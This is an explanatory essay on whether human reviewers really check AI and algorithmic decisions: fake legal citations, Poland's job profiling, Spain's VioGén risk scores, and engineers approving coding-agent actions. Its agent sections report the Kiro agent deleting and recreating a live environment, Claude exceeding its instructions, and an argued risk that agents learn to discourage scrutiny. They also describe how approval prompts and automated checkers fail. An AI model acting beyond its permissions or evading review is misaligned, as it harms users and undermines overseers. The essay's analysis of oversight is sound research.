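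A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each. The barrister denied using AI for her research, but later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. The High Court rejected her explanations as incoherent and referred her and the supervising solicitor to their regulators. It cleared the paralegal, who had done what her supervisor told her.

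The court heard the case together with Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank, in which a solicitor had relied on his client's AI-assisted research. In that £89.4 million claim, 18 of the 45 citations were to cases that did not exist. One of the invented decisions carried the name of the judge dealing with the claim, so the court accepted that the solicitor had not realised it was fake.

English regulators had been warning lawyers about invented citations since 2023, but the High Court concluded that guidance alone was not enough. It told managing partners and heads of chambers (the groups in which barristers practise) to take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that their lawyers understood and followed the rules. Judges would ask in future cases whether these leaders had done so. The court also asked the barristers' regulator to examine how the barrister's chambers had supervised her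 and allocated her work.

This puts pressure on the people who can change working practices, but the court left them to decide what to change. A leader might respond by circulating another policy. Butler Snow already had one, which from June 2023 required its lawyers to get written permission from a practice group leader before using tools like ChatGPT for research. Lunsford, one of those leaders, had never received a request. Manasco still released the firm without sanction because she thought it had made reasonable efforts to prevent the misconduct.

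In April 2026, the elite New York firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a bankruptcy judge for AI-generated errors in an emergency motion (Bloomberg Law, *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination*, 2026). The motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code and cited a case that did not exist, according to Legal Cheek (2026). *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* reports that the firm had AI policies and compulsory training. The firm's usual review also missed the errors, according to Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors*.

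A shortage of money or expertise cannot explain this failure. Above the Law (2026) pointed out that the firm even advises OpenAI on the "safe and ethical deployment" of AI. Urgency may have contributed, but the firm could evidently check citations quickly once it had a reason to. According to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*, the firm learned of the problem on a Thursday, and by Saturday it had reviewed all its other filings in the case and found no more AI errors.

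### Counting the cases

The French researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about invented citations and other false material from AI. It includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, except for a few cases in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. The totals below come from Charlotin's database, The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content in at least 129 documented court*, Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

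| Date | Cases in the database |
|---|---|
| About May 2025 | 129 |
| Late December 2025 | 712 |
| Early May 2026 | 1,398 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

Most of these cases involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). These litigants have no licence to lose, so their errors reveal little about how well professional liability works. In February 2026, the database contained 239 cases involving American lawyers, according to the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a separate British collection, similarly attributes 64 per cent of its entries to people without a lawyer and 18 per cent to lawyers or their firms.

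The Fifth Circuit wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating". But a running total can only go up, and even a rise in new cases each year would not show that sanctions had failed. In this invented example, lawyers become much more careful while the number of known cases grows tenfold:

| | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Filings that lawyers write with AI | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Share containing an invented case | 2% | 0.5% |
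| Share of those that someone catches | 25% | 50% |
| Known cases | 50 | 500 |

AI use has certainly grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96 per cent of summer associates (law students working at firms) used AI at work in 2026, up from 80 per cent a year earlier. Detection has probably improved too, because judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for and can use automated citation checkers.

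Nobody knows how many lawyers used AI and filed correct citations. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by the legal software company Clio, compares about 955 known American cases with roughly 40 million lawsuits filed since January 2023, or one in 41,000. This ratio suggests that the problem is rare across all lawsuits, but it does not measure how often lawyers who use AI cite fake cases, because many of those lawsuits involved no AI and some invented citations must have gone unnoticed.

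The number of new cases now seems to be falling. Robert gives totals of 462, 435 and 376 for the first three quarters of 2026, with 117 so far in the fourth. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200. These numbers will probably rise as Charlotin finds more decisions. If they cover the whole database, it now includes 944 cases from before 2026, up from the 712 it listed in late December 2025.

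The decline is also weak evidence that sanctions work. Charlotin attributes it largely to better AI models and tools, which would reduce fake citations even if lawyers checked no more often than before. That improvement has not been steady. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* measured a hallucination rate of 6.57 per cent for GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, which was significantly higher than the rates for earlier GPT models. Later models may have done better.

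### From fines to disqualification

Early American fines for lawyers were small. The ones that Manasco reviewed in Johnson v. Dunn mostly ranged from $500 to $5,000. Courts still impose such fines, but they also use a wider range of sanctions, as these entries from Charlotin's database for April and May 2026 show:

| Court | Consequences for lawyers |
|---|---|
| Federal court in Kansas | Warning |
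| Federal court in northern California | $1,000 fine, training, and a copy of the order to the client and the bar |
| Federal court in Maine | Loss of the brief, training, and new procedures at the firm |
| Alabama Supreme Court | $17,200, a ban on filing, and referral to the bar |
| Georgia Supreme Court | Six-month suspension from appearing before the court, and training |

Costs can be much higher. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a Florida case that ended in more than $85,000 in legal fees and a disciplinary referral. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that in September 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a lawyer from a case and ordered payment of up to $10,000 in the other side's costs.

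Manasco publicly reprimanded the three Butler Snow lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the Alabama State Bar. She also made them send her order to their clients, opponents and judges in all their other pending cases. One of her reasons was that if fines and embarrassment deterred lawyers, "there would not be so many cases to cite", but a rising number of cases is weak evidence that those penalties don't deter.

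She had better reasons for going beyond a fine. A fine has little effect if the client keeps hiring the lawyer, and Alabama's attorney general still wanted Lunsford. Disqualification takes the lawyer off the case even if the client objects. Sending the order to other courts and opponents makes them more likely to check the lawyer's next filing, which in the incentive model raises the chance that someone traces an error to the signer.

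Disqualification can hurt a client who did nothing wrong and must find a new lawyer. The harm was small in Johnson v. Dunn because the attorney general had other lawyers ready to take over. For a client who had struggled to find a lawyer at all, losing that lawyer could do more harm than the original mistake.

The measures firms adopted are more specific than their earlier warnings. Butler Snow promised to check before every filing that each cited authority exists, is accurate and supports the argument. It also said it needed to make clear that junior lawyers must verify what they sign, even when a senior lawyer sends it to them. Haringey Law Centre now requires its staff to check every citation from a barrister. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that one southern US state changed its court rules in 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist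 and are accurately cited". Rule 11 already implied that duty, but an explicit rule makes it harder for a lawyer to assume that a colleague has done the checking.

There is little good evidence on whether sanctions and warnings work. In June 2026, lawyers for an American anti-pornography group who had been caught citing fake cases filed a corrected brief that contained more of them, according to Masnick, in *ai hallucinations*. In England, a senior crown prosecutor cited an imaginary case to the High Court more than a year after Ayinde. The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI answer to an internet search, according to a report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026). These examples show that sanctions and warnings do not stop every lawyer, but not how many others have become more careful.

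Courts could test whether a new rule reduces citation errors by running an automated citation checker on a random sample of filings each year and comparing error rates before and after the rule. The sample would include correct filings as well as those with false citations. Courts would still need to account for improvements in AI models, perhaps by comparing courts that adopted the rule with courts that did not.

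### Errors that an opponent can find

Opposing lawyers exposed the fake citations in Johnson v. Dunn, Ayinde and the Sullivan & Cromwell case. They had a copy of the filing, the skill to check it and a strong reason to embarrass the other side. Whether a case exists is also a simple question of fact, and the signature on a filing identifies someone who must answer for it. Cigna's patients were much less able to check the denials they received.

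Some lawyers sign filings without checking them, even though they are able to, are personally liable and face a high risk of being caught. In most other fields, errors are harder to find and to trace to a person, so relying on liability alone is risky there. Courts at least have a second, imperfect check when the signer fails. In April 2026, a Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on non-existent authorities, according to Charlotin's database. Opponents may also become less reliable checkers as they use more AI themselves. In June 2026, a judge removed lawyers from a case after finding that both sides had used AI (Amir, 2026, *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*).

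A lawyer may also believe that citations have already been checked. According to Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, an outside lawyer for the insurer State Farm used a legal AI platform that she thought was connected to her firm's research database and checked its own citations. The platform did not check them, and eight filings cited non-existent authorities. She had the power to check the citations and a reason to do so, but she had wrong information about the tool.

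False claims about real cases are harder to catch than invented cases, because someone has to read the decision and compare it with the brief. In a Delaware dispute, Leiske v. Kidd, a lawyer admitted using AI to revise a brief without verifying its citations. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the lawyer's corrected version removed the quotation marks around the invented passages but kept the false descriptions of what the courts had decided.

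## Officials who confirm a computer's score

An opposing lawyer can check in minutes whether a cited case exists. It is much harder to establish that a job centre put an unemployed person in the wrong category, or that the police underestimated the danger a woman was in. Many public bodies try to catch such mistakes by giving an official the final say over a computer's score.

### Poland's job centres

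In 2014, the Polish government began sorting unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. Software calculated the profile from 24 items. Eight, such as age, sex and education, came from existing records, and a clerk entered the rest during an interview. About two-thirds of people were assigned to the second profile, which gave access to the widest range of help. About a third were in the third profile, for those with the least "employment potential", and most of them were offered almost nothing.

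Clerks saw the result and could change it, but did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. A clerk who changed a profile had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded all changes. Clerks mostly lacked the time to consider results in detail, and they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a change, as AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* explains. The average interview in December 2014 took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question. Each clerk was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people.

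The low override rate did not mean staff trusted the tool. In a government evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted the system changed.

Clerks also had more influence than the override rate suggests, because they chose which answers to enter. The form listed 22 reasons why someone might struggle to find work, but homelessness was not one of them. One clerk told the researchers that she entered "too much competition" for people whose main problem was having no address. Another approach was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile, whatever the software calculated. Unemployed people could not correct such choices because they did not see which answers the clerk had ticked.

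Clerks who disagreed with the software might have to answer to a supervisor, but unemployed people had no procedure for appealing against their profile. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. In 2018, the Constitutional Court ruled against it on the more formal ground that parliament should have specified in law what data the system could use. The government abandoned it in 2019.

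### Spain's risk scores for domestic violence

In 2007, Spain's interior ministry introduced VioGén, software that estimates the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner will be attacked again. A police officer fills in a form, and the software produces a risk level that determines how much protection the woman gets. Officers can raise the level, but they accept it about 95 per cent of the time, according to The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024).

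Lobna Hemid went to the police near Madrid in January 2022 after her husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. An officer answered 35 yes-or-no questions, the VioGén software rated her risk as low, and the police accepted the rating. Her husband killed her seven weeks later. The police noted in their report that she was tired and wanted to end the interview. Neighbours who had heard her screams said the police never interviewed them.

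The newspaper also examined judicial reports on 98 women killed after an assessment, and found that VioGén had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk. That is 56 per cent, compared with about 83 per cent of all active cases in 2024. If the share was similar in earlier years, women with low ratings were about a quarter as likely to be killed as women with higher ones. The score was therefore informative, perhaps more than this comparison suggests, because women with higher ratings also received more protection. The ministry objects that some killings happened more than a year after the first assessment or involved a different partner.

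Workload makes it harder for officers to question a score. A commander in Seville said his teams received about 20 new cases a day, and a police union said some officers were each responsible for more than 100 victims. Raising a score also creates work, because each level comes with compulsory protection measures. An overstretched unit therefore has a reason to leave a low score unchanged.

In 2016, Stefany González Escarraman asked for protection from her husband, and a judge refused, citing her VioGén rating and his lack of a criminal record. He killed her about a month later. In 2020, Spain's National Court ordered the interior ministry to pay her family €180,000, AFP reported. García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez (2023) explain in *Sistemas algorítmicos y prevención de la violencia contra las mujeres* that the judgment listed warning signs the police had not weighed properly, including the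 husband's criminal record in the Dominican Republic. They write that the ministry is liable whether the tool or the officers made the mistake, and can then seek to hold the officials responsible.

This arrangement spares the family from working out who was at fault, which may be impossible when the algorithm is secret. Sources disagree even about what the officers did in this case. The New York Times reports that VioGén rated the risk as negligible, whereas del Pozo Pérez (2023) writes that the algorithm rated it as low and the officers reduced that rating without further enquiries. If the second account is right, the officers overrode the computer and made its mistake worse.

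The judge was supposed to provide a separate check but relied partly on the same score. When two officials trust the same score, they offer less protection than if each examined the evidence independently.

Police began using a new version, VioGén 2, in October 2024, according to the Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática (2025). The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the software can no longer rate a woman as facing no risk, and that officers must enter more information about her. The accompanying rules, in the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), took effect in June 2025. Officers must assess the risk before the victim leaves the station, but have up to 72 hours to finalize the assessment. They should seek information from witnesses and relatives as well as the victim. They can still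 raise the computer's rating but not lower it, which protects women from an officer who underestimates the danger.

The VioGén system had 106,972 active cases in October 2026 (elDiario.es, 2026, *El Sistema VioGén cuenta con 949 casos activos*). A senior prosecutor called VioGén 2 a "good" tool that month, but the separate units that assess victims were overloaded or did not yet exist in some places (Bolaños, 2026, *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas*). In December, the ministry was preparing another protocol with new risk factors, which the next government will have to introduce (Borraz, 2026, *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*).

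### The Home Office's recommendations

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend what officials should do next in immigration cases. The tool's training materials mention recommendations about deportations, bail conditions and applications from EU citizens to stay in the country, according to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*. Officials had to explain why they rejected a recommendation, but not why they accepted one.

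There is a reasonable case for asking officials to explain why they disagree with the tool, since explanations can reveal its faults and discourage officials from treating similar people differently on a whim. But in the models of reviewer effort discussed earlier, this rule adds work only to disagreement, so an official with mild doubts can avoid it by accepting. Requiring an explanation for every decision would remove the imbalance but probably produce a lot of copied text. The Home Office could instead ask officials to justify a random sample of their acceptances.

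The Home Office has described IPIC as a rules-based tool for prioritising work and said that a caseworker considers each recommendation on its merits. It does not appear to have published how often caseworkers override recommendations or how long they spend on each one on average, so outsiders cannot tell how thorough the review is. In November 2024, the UK's information regulator allowed the Home Office to withhold parts of the tool's rules because releasing them could harm immigration control (ICO, 2024).

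Officials decide in the Home Secretary's name, so a migrant who goes to court challenges the Home Secretary, not the caseworker. But a migrant who does not know that a tool influenced the decision can hardly argue that the official relied on it too much. Computer Weekly reported that in August 2025 Privacy International complained to the same regulator that IPIC and a tool for reviewing electronic tagging broke data protection law.

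### How to read an override rate

Whether officials are rubber-stamping a tool's scores depends on whether they override the ones that are wrong. A low override rate alone doesn't show rubber-stamping, because a tool that is right 99 per cent of the time should be overridden only about 1 per cent of the time.

Suppose a tool makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 wrong. The table compares four invented reviewers.

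| Reviewer | Overrides | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Overrides at random | 100 | 1 | 99 | 198 |
| Finds some of the errors | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| Finds all of the errors | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the reviewers have the same override rate of 1 per cent, but one nearly doubles the number of errors and another eliminates them. In general, if the tool makes W errors and the reviewer overrides N cases, C of them correctly, the number of errors remaining is:

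> W + N − 2C

A reviewer reduces the number of errors only if more than half of their overrides are correct, so a high override rate does not prove that the review is good. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study were nearly always wrong when they overruled the near-perfect AI.

The threshold changes when one kind of error is worse than the other. If leaving a woman in danger is 20 times as bad as protecting someone who didn't need it, raising her score is worthwhile whenever the chance that she needs protection is more than 1 in 21. Officers should then raise many scores that turn out not to have needed raising.

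Risk scores are also hard to judge as right or wrong. About 14 per cent of women VioGén rated low risk reported being harmed again. Those ratings were not necessarily all mistakes, because some harm is expected even among women at low risk. A woman rated high risk may also escape harm because the police protected her.

As with Cigna's denials, independent specialists could re-examine a sample of the files, preferably without seeing the score. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher quoted by The New York Times, suggests that officials state their decision before seeing the AI's. This would show when they had changed their minds, but would take more time.

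In an experiment published in 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Some had an AI that discriminated, and others had one programmed to be fair. Human oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Participants were equally likely to follow either AI, so their override rates did not show which one was discriminating.

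The fair AI led to less gender bias, but the participants' own prejudices still affected their choices. In interviews, they said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override the AI. The participants were not public officials, who may have different priorities and legal duties. Still, the result casts doubt on whether a government can make a biased tool fair by adding a reviewer.

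### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, argued more broadly in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that the evidence suggests people cannot oversee algorithms effectively, because they struggle to judge how accurate a tool is and often override it in the wrong cases. He examined 41 policies, including some that restrict fully automated decisions and others that require an official to have discretion or "meaningful" input. Nearly all of them assume that people can provide effective oversight.

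If he is right, such a policy can do harm even when everyone follows it. An agency can answer criticism of a flawed tool by saying that an official makes the final decision, which makes the tool easier to adopt. When the tool makes an error, the agency and the software's supplier can blame the official for not catching it. Agudo described a similar pattern, in which the system gets credit for successes while a human is blamed for failures.

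Green wants to put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to show that using one is appropriate for the decision at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, if necessary by running experiments with people and the tool together. The public or its representatives could then review that evidence and reject the agency's proposal.

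In Poland, such a test could have given clerks cases with known mistakes and the usual five minutes for each. If they had corrected almost none, the ministry would have needed to give them more time, improve the software or drop the plan. Lawmakers still rely on the simpler remedy of keeping a human in the loop. Tech Policy Press reported in 2026 that this is becoming the default safeguard for government AI in the United States.

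### Officials who can hear an appeal

Green's critics can reply that requiring proof in advance holds the new system to a higher standard than the old one. Before VioGén, a woman's protection might depend on the instincts of an inexperienced officer on a night shift. The interior ministry says that repeat attacks have fallen from 40 per cent of cases to 15 per cent since 2007. Other changes may have caused part of that drop, but if VioGén caused even some of it, a long delay could have led to deaths. Imperfect reviewers can also be better than none, as they were for Michigan's fraud findings.

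The best reply is that officials can do more than spot errors in a score. They can listen to someone explain why the form does not fit their life, obtain missing evidence and give reasons for a decision. A homeless person in Poland could have told an appeals officer that the listed answers left out the main problem. An official who saw only the completed form would have had little chance of discovering that problem.

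People who appeal also help find the errors. Suppose a tool gets 100 of 10,000 decisions wrong, and 40 per cent of the people affected by a wrong decision appeal, as do 2 per cent of everyone else. The appeals officer receives 238 cases, and the tool was wrong in 40 of them, or about one in six. An official who reviews every decision finds an error in at most one case in 100. The appeals officer can spend 40 times as long on each case for about the same total effort, and starts with a specific complaint to investigate.

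But 60 people with wrong decisions never appeal in this example, and those who most need help may be the least able to ask for it. A hearing also takes too long for a woman in immediate danger. And people can only appeal if they know there is a decision to challenge. Only 35 per cent of women knew their risk score, according to *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, Eticas' outside audit of the Spanish system.

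The right to appeal is therefore a good reason to keep officials with real authority, but it does not answer Green's objection to relying on them to catch errors beforehand. An agency that offers appeals may still have to prove that its routine review works, especially where a mistake could do irreversible harm before anyone has time to appeal.

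## Engineers who approve the work of AI agents

The officials in Poland and Spain had one score to confirm per case. An engineer who supervises an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps with little guidance, may have to approve hundreds of actions in a session.

A company can ask for human approval at several points. While the agent works, the user can allow or refuse its next action, such as deleting a file, through a permission prompt. When the agent finishes a batch of changes, known as a pull request, another engineer reads them before they enter the shared code, a step called code review. Someone may also have to approve the release before customers use the new version.

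Permission prompts often give the user little to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of agents that damaged or lost users' files, gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but a user who approves it allows whatever the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the relevant information is sometimes in a different step. An agent might copy a customer list into a testing folder and, an hour later, publish that folder as part of a website. Each request could look harmless to someone who had forgotten the other.

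Code review shows more of the work but comes later. If the agent misunderstood the task in its first five minutes, the reviewer may receive thousands of lines built on that mistake, and accepting them is easier than starting again. If the agent was working on a live system, it may have caused damage before the review began.

### What a 97 per cent approval rate shows

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A few months earlier, the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93 per cent and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

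A high approval rate, like an official's low override rate, does not by itself show careless review, because most commands are probably safe. It does not show trust either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver, so a company should not assume that someone who keeps clicking "allow" wants the approval prompts to stop.

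Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they are willing to disagree with it. A plan is easier to understand than a command, and users see it before anyone has spent time on the work. But many who reject a plan probably want a different feature or approach, so the figure does not show that people are good at spotting danger in plans.

Anthropic tested whether people would reject dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers did not know which behaviour the study was measuring. Only 143 of them (13.6 per cent) rejected the command. They rejected about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

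Anthropic ran the same commands past auto mode, in which a separate AI model checks the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. It blocked 89 per cent of them. The company's figures imply the following split:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' judgment to auto mode as a second check would have stopped only six more commands, raising the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

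The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so engineers protecting their own code might do better. But low stakes alone would not explain why the testers got worse as they saw more prompts. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make auto mode the default for most of its individual and team customers.

Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. In the study of damaged files, inadequate user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision (some incidents involved both).

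### Amazon's outages

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had several serious failures, including one that lasted nearly six hours and stopped customers from completing purchases. An earlier outage that week led to 120,000 lost orders, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*.

The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted an internal briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" over several months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. In the same note, senior vice-president Dave Treadwell wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts the newspaper's later report that the reference to generative AI had been deleted before the meeting.

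Amazon disputed much of this, saying that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI.

According to NDTV, Business Insider then reported a 90-day "code safety reset" on 335 critical systems, during which engineers needed two reviews before deploying a change. This may be compatible with Amazon's denial if the rule covered all changes to those systems, whether or not AI was involved. Such a rule would also be more useful than one limited to AI-written code, which would have missed the incident Amazon described because the AI only gave advice.

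A senior engineer can become an accountability placeholder as easily as a junior one. Suppose eight engineers each submit five AI-assisted changes a day and a proper review takes 20 minutes. One senior engineer would need more than 13 hours a day to review them all. Amazon had also cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October 2025. Some of its engineers told the Financial Times that the cuts had left their teams with more urgent incidents to handle, but Amazon denied that the cuts had caused the increase in outages.

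An earlier failure at Amazon's cloud business had a simpler remedy. In December 2025, engineers let the company's Kiro coding agent make changes to a system, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". This disrupted a customer cost calculator for 13 hours. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and introduced mandatory peer review for access to systems that customers use. Correct access controls could have prevented the deletion even if nobody had been watching.

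In June 2026, Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, told The Register that people cannot reliably approve agents' actions repeatedly. He said they do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job" (quoted in The Next Web, 2026). He compared them to hospital staff who stop responding to alarms after weeks of false ones.

Brandwine prefers "accountability end to end". Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, and the logs record which person it acted for. If Brandwine's agent writes a script that causes an outage, he is responsible even if he never approved the script. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, notes that Amazon sells AI services and would benefit if customers could run agents without stopping for approval. That is a reason to look for independent evidence, but the decline in Anthropic's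 experiment fits Brandwine's description.

His proposal is fair to the person named in the log if that person chose the task, decided what the agent could access and could have refused to use the agent. If the employer made those choices, the named person is an accountability placeholder, and the log only makes them easier to identify.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) go further than Brandwine, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer." They argue that agents produce more material than a person can follow, so users fall back on quick judgments. The paper also extends Bainbridge's argument about fading skills to people who must supervise an agent while using it for their own work.

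They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's reactions. If tired users approve plans that are confident and easy to skim, and a developer treats those approvals as a sign of quality, later agents may learn to produce plans that discourage scrutiny.

Mitchell and colleagues present no experiment of their own, but some of the evidence they cite comes from software. In one study, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other evidence is less direct, such as a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. Anthropic's results support the idea that attention declines within a session, but a tired reviewer may recover overnight. It is plausible, but much less certain, that months of supervising agents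 damages an engineer's ability to oversee them.

There is also some evidence that experienced users change how they supervise. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, cites an Anthropic study in which the share of sessions with full automatic approval rose from about 20 per cent among new users to over 40 per cent among experienced ones. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in 9 per cent of turns rather than 5 per cent. They may have switched from approving every step to intervening when something looked wrong. The figures do not show whether they intervened at the right moments.

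Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. Their remedies include asking users to record their own view before seeing the agent's, rotating reviewers, and having engineers regularly work without AI. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, but warn that employers could misuse this monitoring to judge workers' performance.

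### One person and a very large system

Even an alert engineer may be unable to understand everything an agent has built. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports a 90-minute discussion among 22 practitioners and researchers at a conference in Germany. The group agreed that a human must remain accountable for AI-assisted work, and one participant, speaking as a lawyer, wanted "one human who is accountable and who I can punish".

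But participants doubted this could work for a very large system managed by AI. One predicted that people would not accept a single person answering for it. Either the company that supplies the AI would have to pay for the damage, or the organisation using it would need enough staff to really oversee the system.

Another participant thought engineers could still be responsible for a component without knowing how it works inside, provided it is contained and its behaviour can be measured from outside. This is a reasonable reply, since engineers already depend on plenty of code they have never read. The argument is weaker when an agent can change many components at once, or when nobody has thought to measure the property that fails.

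The discussion shows what worries some specialists, but most engineers may not share those concerns. The participants all came from one conference. Of the 18 who returned a questionnaire, 12 held academic posts and six rated themselves novices with AI tools.

### Alternatives to constant approval

The simplest alternative is to ask engineers for approval less often. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), warns that sending every action to a person produces "rubber-stamp approvals". It recommends pausing only for high-risk actions and giving the reviewer enough context to decide. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and similarly finds that, beyond some point, asking for more approvals makes the system less safe.

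A rough calculation with Anthropic's figures shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent asks for approval 500 times in a session. Even if the user catches 17 per cent of dangerous commands in the first 50 prompts and 5 per cent after that, they catch only about 6 per cent overall. If the agent instead asks about only the 20 riskiest actions, and these include 70 per cent of the dangerous ones, the user catches about 12 per cent of all dangerous commands. That is still far too few, so the prompts also need to be much more informative. For an irreversible action, the prompt could state what the agent will delete, whether a backup exists and which instruction the agent thinks it is following.

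In a test on 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond its instructions, an early version of auto mode missed 17 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. The user knows best what they meant, and Anthropic still advises customers to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

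Automatic tests can check every change without fatigue, and they are good at catching failures that someone has anticipated, such as a checkout page that no longer accepts payment. But they cannot establish that the agent built what the customer needed, and a reviewer who assumes that they can may stop reading the code. Removing approval prompts may also move the burden to code review. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25 per cent more pull requests, each of which may need a reviewer.

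Limits on access are the most dependable safeguard against the worst accidents, because they do not require anyone to notice a mistake in time. An agent without access to the live customer database cannot delete it, and a tested backup makes many other errors reversible. But a tightly restricted agent can do less, so employees push for broader access. Companies can also set the limits incorrectly, as Amazon did with Kiro. Brandwine says none of Amazon's layers of protection is foolproof.

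Making the company liable gives it a reason to pay for these measures. Most software engineers are judgment-proof, meaning they could not pay the full damages if held liable, and they have no professional licence to lose. Their employer decides which systems the agent can access and whether a release can wait, so it should bear the loss when a customer is harmed, even if an engineer clicked "approve".

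The AI supplier could share that liability, much as Britain's Automated Vehicles Act makes a company responsible for how a self-driving car drives. A supplier can improve the agent for every customer at once. But a carmaker's system is approved for particular roads and conditions, while a coding agent's supplier may not know whether a customer has connected it to a test website or a hospital's records. It makes sense to hold the supplier responsible for defects in the agent and its safeguards, and the customer responsible for the access it gave the agent. Many accidents will involve both, and courts would have to divide the loss, as the jury did between Tesla and George McGee.

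## European law on when a human has really decided

Many legal rights in Europe depend on whether a person really took part in a decision. The central rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which took effect in 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a loan would usually be significant enough, as would closing an account that a driver needs for work.

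### The word "solely"

A company may still automate such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. In general, the company must then tell the person about the automation, explain the logic involved and let them bring any challenge to a human.

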